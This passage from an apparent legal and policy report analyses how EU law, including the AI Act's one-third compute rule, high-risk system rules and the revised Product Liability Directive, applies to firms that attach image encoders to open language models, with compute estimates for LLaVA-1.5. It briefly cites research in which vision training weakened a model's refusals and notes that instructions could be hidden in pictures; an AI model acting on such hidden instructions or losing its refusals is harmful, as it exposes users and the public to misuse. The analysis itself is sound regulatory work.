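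The older Gemma terms and BigCode's licence are harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate. BigCode's bans on creating malware and exploiting minors fit that description. Google's bans on spam and sexually explicit content are harder to justify on those grounds, and Google can also change its list of prohibited uses. Both licensors reserve the right to restrict use remotely, but only when a user breaches their terms. BigCode's licence is more likely to qualify than Google's, but neither is certain to. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

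Even without the exemption, A would have to give its test results to the authorities on request, but not to B. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the information A would have to give businesses: intended tasks, input and output formats, integration requirements, and the data used for training and testing. The list does not include refusal rates. A would also owe this information only to businesses that build AI systems. D would normally qualify, and so would B if it ran its own chat service, but B might not if it only published weights.

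A still has to publish some information to qualify for the exemption, including the model's capabilities, limitations and types of input, so B can learn that A's model accepts only text. But A doesn't have to keep the formal record of its testing that the authorities could otherwise request. Businesses that build systems on a model can complain to the EU's AI Office when the model's provider breaks the Act, but B and D can't complain about missing documents that A wasn't required to provide.

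Meta's more restrictive licence thus gives it more documentation duties than Google has for Gemma 4, assuming Gemma 4 meets the other conditions. The Llama duties are not all due yet, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before August 2025. The move to Apache 2.0 gives integrators clearer rights to modify models but may weaken their claim to information. Whether B must produce its own documentation depends on whether the Act treats it as a provider.

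### Who can enforce the licence

The licensor has the clearest right to act against a licensee who modifies the model. Meta and Google can each terminate their licence if the licensee breaches it, and the licensee must then delete its copies. Both companies chose California courts for disputes. BigCode makes its use restrictions a condition of the licence and describes the document as both a copyright licence and a contract. The contract could be important if a court decided that copyright does not protect model weights.

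It is less clear who can enforce the restrictions that B passes on. Google requires B to include them in its agreements as an "enforceable provision" but does not specify who could enforce it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) criticises similar wording in a responsible-AI licence because the licensee must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them. D cannot rely on A's licence to make B test the combined model, because A never required a test.

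A licensor may also have trouble detecting a breach. Meta cannot see what goes into or comes out of models that others run, and it provides an email address for reporting violations. BigCode reserves the right to restrict a model remotely but acknowledges in its FAQ that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. Remote restriction could work only with a hosted model, where the operator can revoke access.

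Neither Meta's FAQ nor BigCode's mentions a licensor ending a licence because of a breach. A breach involving weakened refusals would be especially hard to prove. Under the Llama licence, for example, Meta would have to show that B knew of the danger and failed to disclose it, or that B weakened the refusals intentionally; showing that B never ran a test would not be enough.

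## When EU law treats the modifier as the provider of the model

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A is the provider of the backbone. It is less clear whether B becomes the provider of the combined model, because no article of the Act gives a test for this. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, only notes that others may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one.

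Attaching an encoder almost never makes B a provider under the test the European Commission proposed in the same guidelines that explain the open-source exemption. Even if it did, B would mostly have to provide documentation, because the Act requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. It formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, a University of Trento summary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines. It describes the same rules as the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision.

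### The one-third rule

The Commission calls anyone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose AI model a downstream modifier. In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of a significant change is the amount of training compute:

C_modification > C_original / 3

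The general test is in paragraph 62 of the July 2025 text and the threshold is in paragraph 63, although some of the document's cross-references place the threshold in paragraph 60.

If B does not know how much compute A used, B should estimate it. A fixed threshold applies only if B cannot. That threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.

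The one-third rule applies only to modifiers acting independently of the original provider. If the provider attaches an encoder to its own backbone, or has someone do so on its behalf, the European Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. The provider must then keep its documentation up to date, however little compute the attachment took. An independent company could attach the same encoder to the same backbone without any new paperwork if it used too little compute to meet the one-third threshold.

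The model rules apply to B only if B supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity and the model can handle a wide range of tasks. A free release can count as commercial activity, but a hobby project with no business behind it may not. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training used ten times the usual compute threshold.

### The sum for LLaVA-1.5-13B

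The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 shows how far a typical attachment is from the threshold. Its backbone is Vicuna with 13 billion weights, which derives from Meta's Llama 2. For a large language model of this type, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 covers about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, the backbone took 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

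For the attachment, it is easier to start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed used. Attaching the encoder took about a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission's example assumes 300 trillion operations per second for an A100 and 50% utilisation. Setting utilisation to 100% gives an upper limit on the compute used.

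| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the backbone | 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Threshold for a modifier | One third of the backbone | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Attaching the encoder, at most | 8 × 86,400 × 300 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |

Attaching the encoder used at most 0.13% of the backbone's training compute, well below the 33% threshold. Reaching the threshold would take the same eight chips about 250 days at full speed.

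A second estimate supports the first. The two training stages use about 1.2 million examples in total. If each example averages 1,000 tokens, including 576 for the image, the 6 × P × D formula gives roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the hardware estimate at 50% utilisation. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, and these inputs are approximate, but an error by a factor of 100 would not change the answer.

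The margin is even larger for newer backbones, because developers now train small models on far more text. The Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training a backbone with 8 billion weights on that many tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and eight A100s would need more than seven years to reach a third of that compute.

The smaller LLaVA-1.5, which most of the research on lost refusals used, has a 7-billion-weight backbone that took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train by the same formula. That is below the 10²³ level for general-purpose models. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose because of its range of abilities, but only as an exception.

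### Counting the encoder's own training

The sum leaves out training the encoder, which OpenAI had finished before anyone built LLaVA. A rough estimate for that training is 256 Nvidia V100 chips running for 12 days. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 80 times the upper limit for the attachment. Counting it would raise the modification from 0.13% to about 11% of the backbone's compute, still well below a third.

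With a smaller backbone, the encoder's training compute could take B over the threshold. If A's model only just exceeded 10²³ FLOP, an encoder trained with slightly more than twice the compute of LLaVA's encoder would be enough.

The annex to the guidelines does not settle whether B should count the encoder. The European Commission defines training compute in two ways:

- For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights.
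- For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute. This expressly includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into the model.

An encoder is a set of existing weights, so its training counts towards the cumulative figure. For an ordinary model, the text supports either counting the encoder's training towards the one-third threshold or leaving it out. The encoder's weights become part of the combined model, and training updated them. But the one-third rule refers to compute "used for the modification", and C trained the encoder before there was any modification. That wording favours leaving the encoder out, as does the practical point that B may not know how much compute C used. The Commission gives no example with an added encoder.

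### Image input as a new capability

Compute is only an indicator of a significant change. LLaVA can answer questions about a photograph, which Vicuna could not do, and this looks like a significant change in capabilities regardless of how much compute it took.

Some of the European Commission's reasoning supports that view. The Commission lists a model's types of input and output among the facts relevant to its capabilities. It also relies on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. An integrator adds an encoder to change what the model can do.

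Other parts of the guidelines support the opposite conclusion. The Commission looks at what a model generates when deciding whether it is general-purpose, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. Adding an image encoder changes only the inputs a model accepts, so LLaVA still generates text, as Vicuna did.

The European Commission's web pages differ in emphasis. In its FAQ, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, refers to significant modifications and gives no figure. Lawyers and compliance specialists mostly follow the wider test, treating compute as one criterion among several. Examples are *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, and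 *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Endal, Vcric and colleagues.

The wider reading fits the wording better. The guidelines mention capabilities separately and describe the threshold as indicative, while the FAQ is a simplified account of the guidelines. But B could reasonably rely on the FAQ, and it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a small company for doing so. Until the Court of Justice rules on this, an integrator below the threshold probably faces little risk under the model rules.

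Neither reading depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests. On the wider reading, B becomes a provider because the model can now process images, even if it still refuses every harmful request. Answering more harmful requests is a change in what the model tends to do, which doesn't make it more general or more capable.

Only the systemic risk part of the test could cover weakened refusals, and the Act reserves that term for risks specific to the most advanced models. If the text-only design of such a model limited its use in laboratory work, as with gpt-oss, adding an encoder might significantly change the biological risk while using very little compute.

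### What a provider has to do

If B becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. The European Commission bases this limit on a recital that suggests adding information about the changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. The table assumes that B places the combined model on the EU market.

| Duty | B is not a provider | B is the provider of an ordinary model | B is the provider of a model with systemic risk |
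|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model | No | Yes, about the modification, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | No | Yes, for the data B used | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if B is based elsewhere | No | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No | No | Yes |
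| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

For an ordinary model, the documentation must describe how B tested the model and the results. This gives B a reason to run some tests, but it does not require B to measure refusals, with or without images. An integrator that publishes under a qualifying open licence does not have to keep this documentation.

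The duties for systemic risk are much closer to a retest. If A's model has systemic risk and B changes it enough to become a provider, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. B then has to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods and test it against deliberate attacks. The purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, so B could meet these duties and still learn little about how often the model helps with small-scale fraud or how many harmless questions it refuses.

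Compute alone will put very few integrators in this position. If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, B would need about 16,000 times the compute of the LLaVA attachment. A change that used less compute would bring these duties only if the Commission found it significant on other grounds.

### Who is responsible below the threshold

The Commission does not state who is responsible when B's change is too small to make B a provider. Orrick infers that the original provider, A, remains responsible for compliance. If so, A would have to update its documentation to cover an image model that B built. The voluntary code of practice for these models, which several large developers have signed, also requires updates when relevant information changes.

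A would have trouble doing this because the Act does not require B to tell A about the modification, and anyone can download open weights without contacting A. Orrick suggests that A use its contracts to require licensees to report modifications, allow audits, restrict certain changes and make licensees pay for any fines they cause. These terms suit a commercial licence between two companies. If A put them in an open licence, it could lose the open-source exemption, which depends on everyone being free to modify the model.

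Orrick's inference is also weaker than it first appears. The European Commission counts later development as part of the original model's life only if the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, carries it out. It adds that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies the model. B does not act for A, so the passage gives little support for requiring A to document B's work, and it is more likely that nobody has to.

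The gap affects D most directly. The Act's documentation duties exist partly so that businesses know the capabilities and limitations of the models they build on. If B is not a provider, D may receive A's documentation for a text-only model and have no right to documentation for the model it actually uses.

In many cases, a company that modifies a model may become its provider through branding. Orrick suggests that this happens when a licensee places the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion in *The regulation of fine-tuning* by analogy with a rule for high-risk systems, arguing that a company that uses its reputation to promote a model should be responsible for it. They add that a company can avoid this by choosing an invented name with no link to its own, such as "UnicornGPT".

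If they are right, B is a provider in the simple case used here, because it publishes the combined model under its own name. But the Commission's guidelines make a modifier a provider only if the change is significant, and renaming a model does not change it. Endal and colleagues describe a company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own brand and concluded that it was not a model provider, because it had only changed the prompts and added a document search. The branding is a plausible argument for treating B as a provider, but B cannot tell in advance whether that argument would succeed.

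A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If A is outside the EU and clearly excludes its model from distribution and use in the EU, but B or D builds the model into a system and sells that system there, the European Commission treats the seller as the model's provider. Meta's restriction on its multimodal Llama models probably does not have this effect, because it allows the sale of products containing those models to EU users.

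It is also unclear how to count a series of small changes. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case their changes together exceed a third. This advice does not cover a chain in which B attaches the encoder, D trains the result on its own recordings, and each stays far below the threshold. An April 2025 draft partly addressed this for the largest models. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to the original's, first took the total above 10²⁵ FLOP. The final rules on modifiers do not include this test.

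### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose compute because many organisations have to work out whether they are providers, and most can estimate compute without testing anything. Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data, so one threshold can replace two.

A relative threshold is meant to treat large and small models alike. The compute needed to train on a given amount of extra data grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of weights. A fixed limit would therefore cover modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones.

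The threshold also fits the duties it triggers. A modifier that uses a third of the original compute has probably used a great deal of new data, and the copyright policy and training summary both concern training data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change. It accepts that few modifiers meet the threshold today, but expects more to do so and may change its approach as the technology develops.

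This is a good argument for sparing small companies paperwork about minor changes, but it is much weaker as a guide to safety. The reasoning about data and weights assumes that a modifier gives the same network more of the same training, while an encoder adds a new kind of input. In Lee and colleagues' study, vision training that took a fraction of one percent of the original compute badly weakened Llama 2 Chat's refusals.

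### Measuring changes in behaviour

An alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research service, proposes two direct measures.

One measure compares capability profiles. A tester scores the original and the modified model in four areas of cognitive ability and adds up the absolute differences:

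d = Σ |C_original,i − C_modified,i|

If the scores change from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 3, 3.5, 2 and 5.5, the distance is 1, because the loss of 0.5 in one area and the gain of 0.5 in another add up instead of cancelling out. The modified model counts as new if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

The other measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

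κ = (c_observed − c_expected) / (1 − c_expected)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means they always choose the same answers, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so it also detects changes in confidence.

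Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions, but such profiles are the wrong choice for detecting lost refusals. In Lee and colleagues' study, the model's average score on general tests stayed the same while its refusals collapsed. The distance between two profiles would reveal gains and losses that an unchanged average may hide, but profiles are not designed to detect a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. They also cannot compare the two models on pictures, because the original model cannot take a test that includes them.

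The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its propensities, and so its risks, change. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. Comparing individual answers could also work if the questions were harmful requests and the tester recorded which ones each model refused. But B would then be running the text part of a retest to find out whether it had any duties.

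Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered proxies that are easier to measure, including the cost of the change, the compute, and the amount and variety of data. They concluded that no one can set a threshold for these without experiments, because the effect depends on the training method. LoRA, for example, takes less compute than full fine-tuning. They add that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, which suggests that a threshold based on added abilities would be far too high to catch lost refusals.

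Their proposed experiment would apply one method at different strengths to several models, measure how behaviour changes and check whether the proxy predicts those changes. The modifications they discuss include fine-tuning, pruning and reducing numerical precision, but not adding encoders, so someone would have to run the experiment separately for encoders. They leave the thresholds to policymakers.

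### Combining compute with a check for risks

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add a second way to become a provider. The modifier would also carry out a consequence scan, a short structured review of what could go wrong. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. If the scan showed major risks from the modification, the modifier would be a provider even if the modification used very little compute.

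They considered requiring full tests after every change, which would fit the Act's focus on risk, but thought this too burdensome for companies with little technical capacity. They also rejected relying on compute alone, since even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. If only the original provider had duties, they argue, someone could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the resulting hate bot.

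In Hacker and Holweg's examples of a scan, the warning sign is usually the content of the data. Well-curated industrial data raises little concern, while news reports that accuse people of crimes suggest a risk of false accusations. But data that weakens refusals often looks as harmless as industrial data, and removing the unsafe items from LLaVA's training set did not prevent this weakening. A reviewer who knew the research on encoders would see the risk, but one who only read the data would probably miss it.

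"Major risk" is also a matter of judgement, and B would be judging its own work with an interest in finding no such risk. Hacker and Holweg proposed the hybrid test in response to the April 2025 draft, but the Commission kept compute as the only indicative criterion in the final version. Even under their test, an integrator with an ordinary backbone would take on only the documentation duties, because they reserve the evaluation duties for changes in systemic risk.

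Their recommendation on testing goes further than their test for provider status. They propose that A test the base model in general use and publish the results, and the modifier test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. If A keeps a copy of the base version, anyone can run the same harmful request on both models and see whether a fault predates the modification. The text half of a retest makes the same comparison.

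The threshold could also be lower. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) studied ways of making a model more capable without using the compute that triggers regulation. They found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in a language model's general performance, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning above 15% towards the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

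Pistillo and Villalobos were concerned with total compute, not with who becomes the provider of a modified model, but the 15% figure is a useful comparison. A rule set at that level would not cover LLaVA-1.5-13B either, because attaching the encoder used 0.13%, or about 11% with the encoder's own training. They also point out that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they would adjust the thresholds for this. An integrator who joins two finished networks saves compute in the same way. But Pistillo and Villalobos chose their figures according to gains in capability, and a threshold low enough to cover most cases of lost refusals would cover almost every fine-tuned model.

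While the rules remain unsettled, Endal and colleagues describe two approaches a business can take. The cautious one is to treat every modification as if it might make the business a provider, and to document it. The pragmatic one is to accept provider duties only if the change clearly affects the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold. Either way, they recommend a risk assessment after any change. Even under the pragmatic approach, B would need a retest to show that the model's behaviour has not clearly changed, and published research suggests that it often has.

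### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, did not delay these powers, according to Mayer Brown.

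After four months, no fine or published decision appears to have applied the one-third rule to a modifier. It is therefore unknown whether the Commission would treat adding image or speech input as a significant change, or would follow its FAQ and look only at compute. The Commission could in principle use its power to evaluate models to have a combined model independently retested. But that power is meant for supervising model providers, and the Commission has said it will work cooperatively and in proportion to the risk, so a small integrator below the threshold is an unlikely target.

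Many popular backbones, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, were released before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a business must do if it substantially modifies one of these models during this transition period. The business might have to document its changes months before the provider has to document the original model.

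## Substantial modification in EU product safety and liability law

Under EU product law, whether a modified product counts as new depends on how the change affects its purpose and risks, not on a compute threshold. Attaching an encoder almost never meets the one-third rule for model providers, but it can still be a substantial modification under the older product-law test.

Two laws apply the idea of substantial modification to AI. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems determine who must reassess a changed system. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays if a changed product injures someone.

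### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The idea comes from the European Commission's Blue Guide. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the guide's criteria. A modified product is a new product if all three of these are true:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
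2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

An image encoder changes what a language model can do, so it meets the first criterion unless A's risk assessment already covered image input. Weaker refusals would meet the second criterion, as would dangers that arise only when an image is combined with a question. B meets the third by releasing the model commercially.

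The Blue Guide is not binding, and it covers products under EU safety legislation, such as machinery and medical devices. A language model published as a set of weights is not such a product, so the guide affects B mainly through the laws that borrow from it.

The guide also limits how much testing a modifier must repeat. A new product needs a new assessment, but its maker can reuse earlier tests of anything the change did not affect. If B kept the backbone frozen, the tests it could reuse would mainly be A's text tests of that backbone.

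### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act applies the concept of substantial modification to AI systems, which are finished applications usually built around a model. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

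The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that the system meets them. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers carry out this assessment themselves for seven of the eight listed areas. Only systems in the eighth area, biometrics, may need an outside body to assess them.

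Article 3(23) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a change of software architecture as an example. Adding an encoder and an adapter arguably fits that description.

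Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using it. This is the closest EU law comes to an explicit duty to retest after someone attaches an encoder. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended Article 43 in July 2026, but the recital explaining the amendment mentions changes to the third paragraph and none to the fourth.

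Article 25 determines who has to carry out the new assessment. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, included on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing, all of which a company planning a retest would want. But the duty applies to whoever first supplied the system, so A probably escapes it if it published only weights. An original provider can also avoid the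 duty by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done.

### A recruitment tool that starts to analyse video

In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates and recommends who would suit the job. CERRE considers these changes probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider and need its own conformity assessment.

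The case is fairly easy because the retailer changes the purpose, the data and the functions. If it only added the video feature and still used the tool for outside applicants to the same jobs, the purpose would arguably be unchanged, and the answer would depend on whether the video affects compliance. It probably does, because the vendor measured accuracy and bias on written applications, and the tool may judge people differently depending on their faces, accents or lighting.

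CERRE's typology of changes that may alter a system's risk supports this reading, since it lists "the addition of new data modalities" among changes to the model, alongside fine-tuning and architecture changes. The other groups cover changes to the surrounding system, such as new tools or revised system prompts; changes to safeguards, such as filters; and organisational changes, such as different arrangements for human oversight. CERRE offers the typology as material for official guidance and does not suggest that every listed change is substantial.

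Suppose the vendor had planned the video feature from the start, and its conformity assessment had named the encoder, described the recordings it would accept and reported error rates for different groups of applicants. If the retailer later switched the feature on within those limits, this would not be a substantial modification, because the vendor had planned for the change in the assessment.

The outcome is less clear if the vendor had written only that future versions might accept video. For systems that continue to learn after release, the provider must have determined the changes in advance and documented them. The Act sets no such standard for other planned changes. But if a vague sentence were enough, a vendor could avoid a new assessment without anyone having tested the feature, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. CERRE notes that providers can decide strategically how broad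 to make the initial assessment, since a broader one leaves less for others to reassess later.

Several of CERRE's other variants have no clear answer: extending the tool to all jobs, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. A system can also become less reliable without anyone modifying it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital tool estimates the risk of surgery, and a separate alarm system uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors each patient. An update to the first tool can make the alarms less accurate.

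A new conformity assessment would not necessarily test whether the model refuses harmful requests, because the recruitment tool could meet its accuracy requirements without anyone sending it one. Refusals would become relevant if applicants or staff could ask the model their own questions, since risk management under the Act includes reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Chatbots without an assessed baseline

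Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot normally has no such assessment, because nobody has offered it for a high-risk purpose. It therefore has no assessed purpose or documented level of accuracy to compare the changed system with. This means B can attach an encoder to A's chat model and weaken its refusals without making a substantial modification under the Act.

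The high-risk rules can apply later if someone changes the purpose. CERRE describes a company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its recruitment software, sends it batches of CVs and gets a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the model. D would be in the same position if it built such a tool on B's image model. D's conformity assessment would have to cover the model as D uses it, including with any photographs or scanned documents.

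The case is harder when an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

B could also make its own service high-risk through its marketing. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, summarised by datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. B would therefore risk this classification by advertising a chat service for any task. An open-source licence would not help, because the Act's exemption for open-source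 systems does not cover high-risk ones.

When D builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires D and anyone who supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing what information and technical access D will receive. Open licences do not give D this right to information. Suppliers of openly licensed tools and components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. C is probably exempt because its encoder only outputs vectors, but A and B, which supply the backbone and the combined model, probably are not.

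It is hard to see how this would work for open weights. D may have downloaded B's model without contacting anyone, and may never have dealt with A, whose backbone the model contains. CERRE adds that a provider who has forbidden high-risk modifications may still owe this information, because the paragraph makes no exception for such providers.

### Later deadlines and missing guidance

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

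In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. No final version appears to have come out by early December. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical software does. It also suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification.

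Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, contains a more detailed test for software updates. The factors include whether an update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. An image encoder would do both, since an attacker could put instructions inside a picture. CERRE recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds, because the Act covers only cybersecurity.

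### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. It replaces a 1985 law and classes software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It does not mention model weights separately. A recital excludes information and "mere source code", but weights that a company supplies to run in a working product are probably software, or at least a component.

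*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a May 2026 correction, included in the official consolidated version, changed this to "after 8 December".

Earlier releases, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. B's new image model could therefore fall under the new Directive while its backbone does not.

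Under the Directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves. An applicant wrongly rejected by the recruitment tool would therefore have no claim, nor would someone who lost money to a fraud planned with the model's help. Both might have claims under other laws.

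Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

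### When the modifier becomes a manufacturer

The Directive first refers to product safety law. If that law has a threshold for substantial modification, the same threshold applies to liability, so for a high-risk AI system the relevant definition is the one in the AI Act. If there is no such threshold, a modification is substantial when it

- changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and
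- changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

This second test, which closely follows the Blue Guide, would probably apply to a general-purpose image model. The definition requires a change in both the product's functions and its risk profile, but the European Parliament and Council worded the test more loosely in a recital, where a change in either is enough.

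Image input changes the model's performance, so the harder question for B is whether the risk has increased. Refusals are directly relevant here, unlike under the compute rule. A loss of refusals like the one Lee and colleagues measured in Llama 2 Chat would be strong evidence of increased risk. If B's retest showed no such loss, B could argue that its change was not substantial, but it would still have to address hazards that arise only when a picture is combined with a question.

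Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", which raises a problem for open models because Apache 2.0 and similar licences expressly allow modification. If such a licence counts as consent, B's changes are within A's control, and A may be liable for the modified model without ever having seen it.

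A general copyright licence is probably not enough to show that a manufacturer consents to the integration of a component. According to a recital, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making integration technically possible or by not prohibiting it. The recital gives the example of a smart appliance maker that does consent, by agreeing to let another company supply updates for its appliances. But an express right to modify goes further than silence, and no court has yet ruled on whether a licence granting that right amounts to consent.

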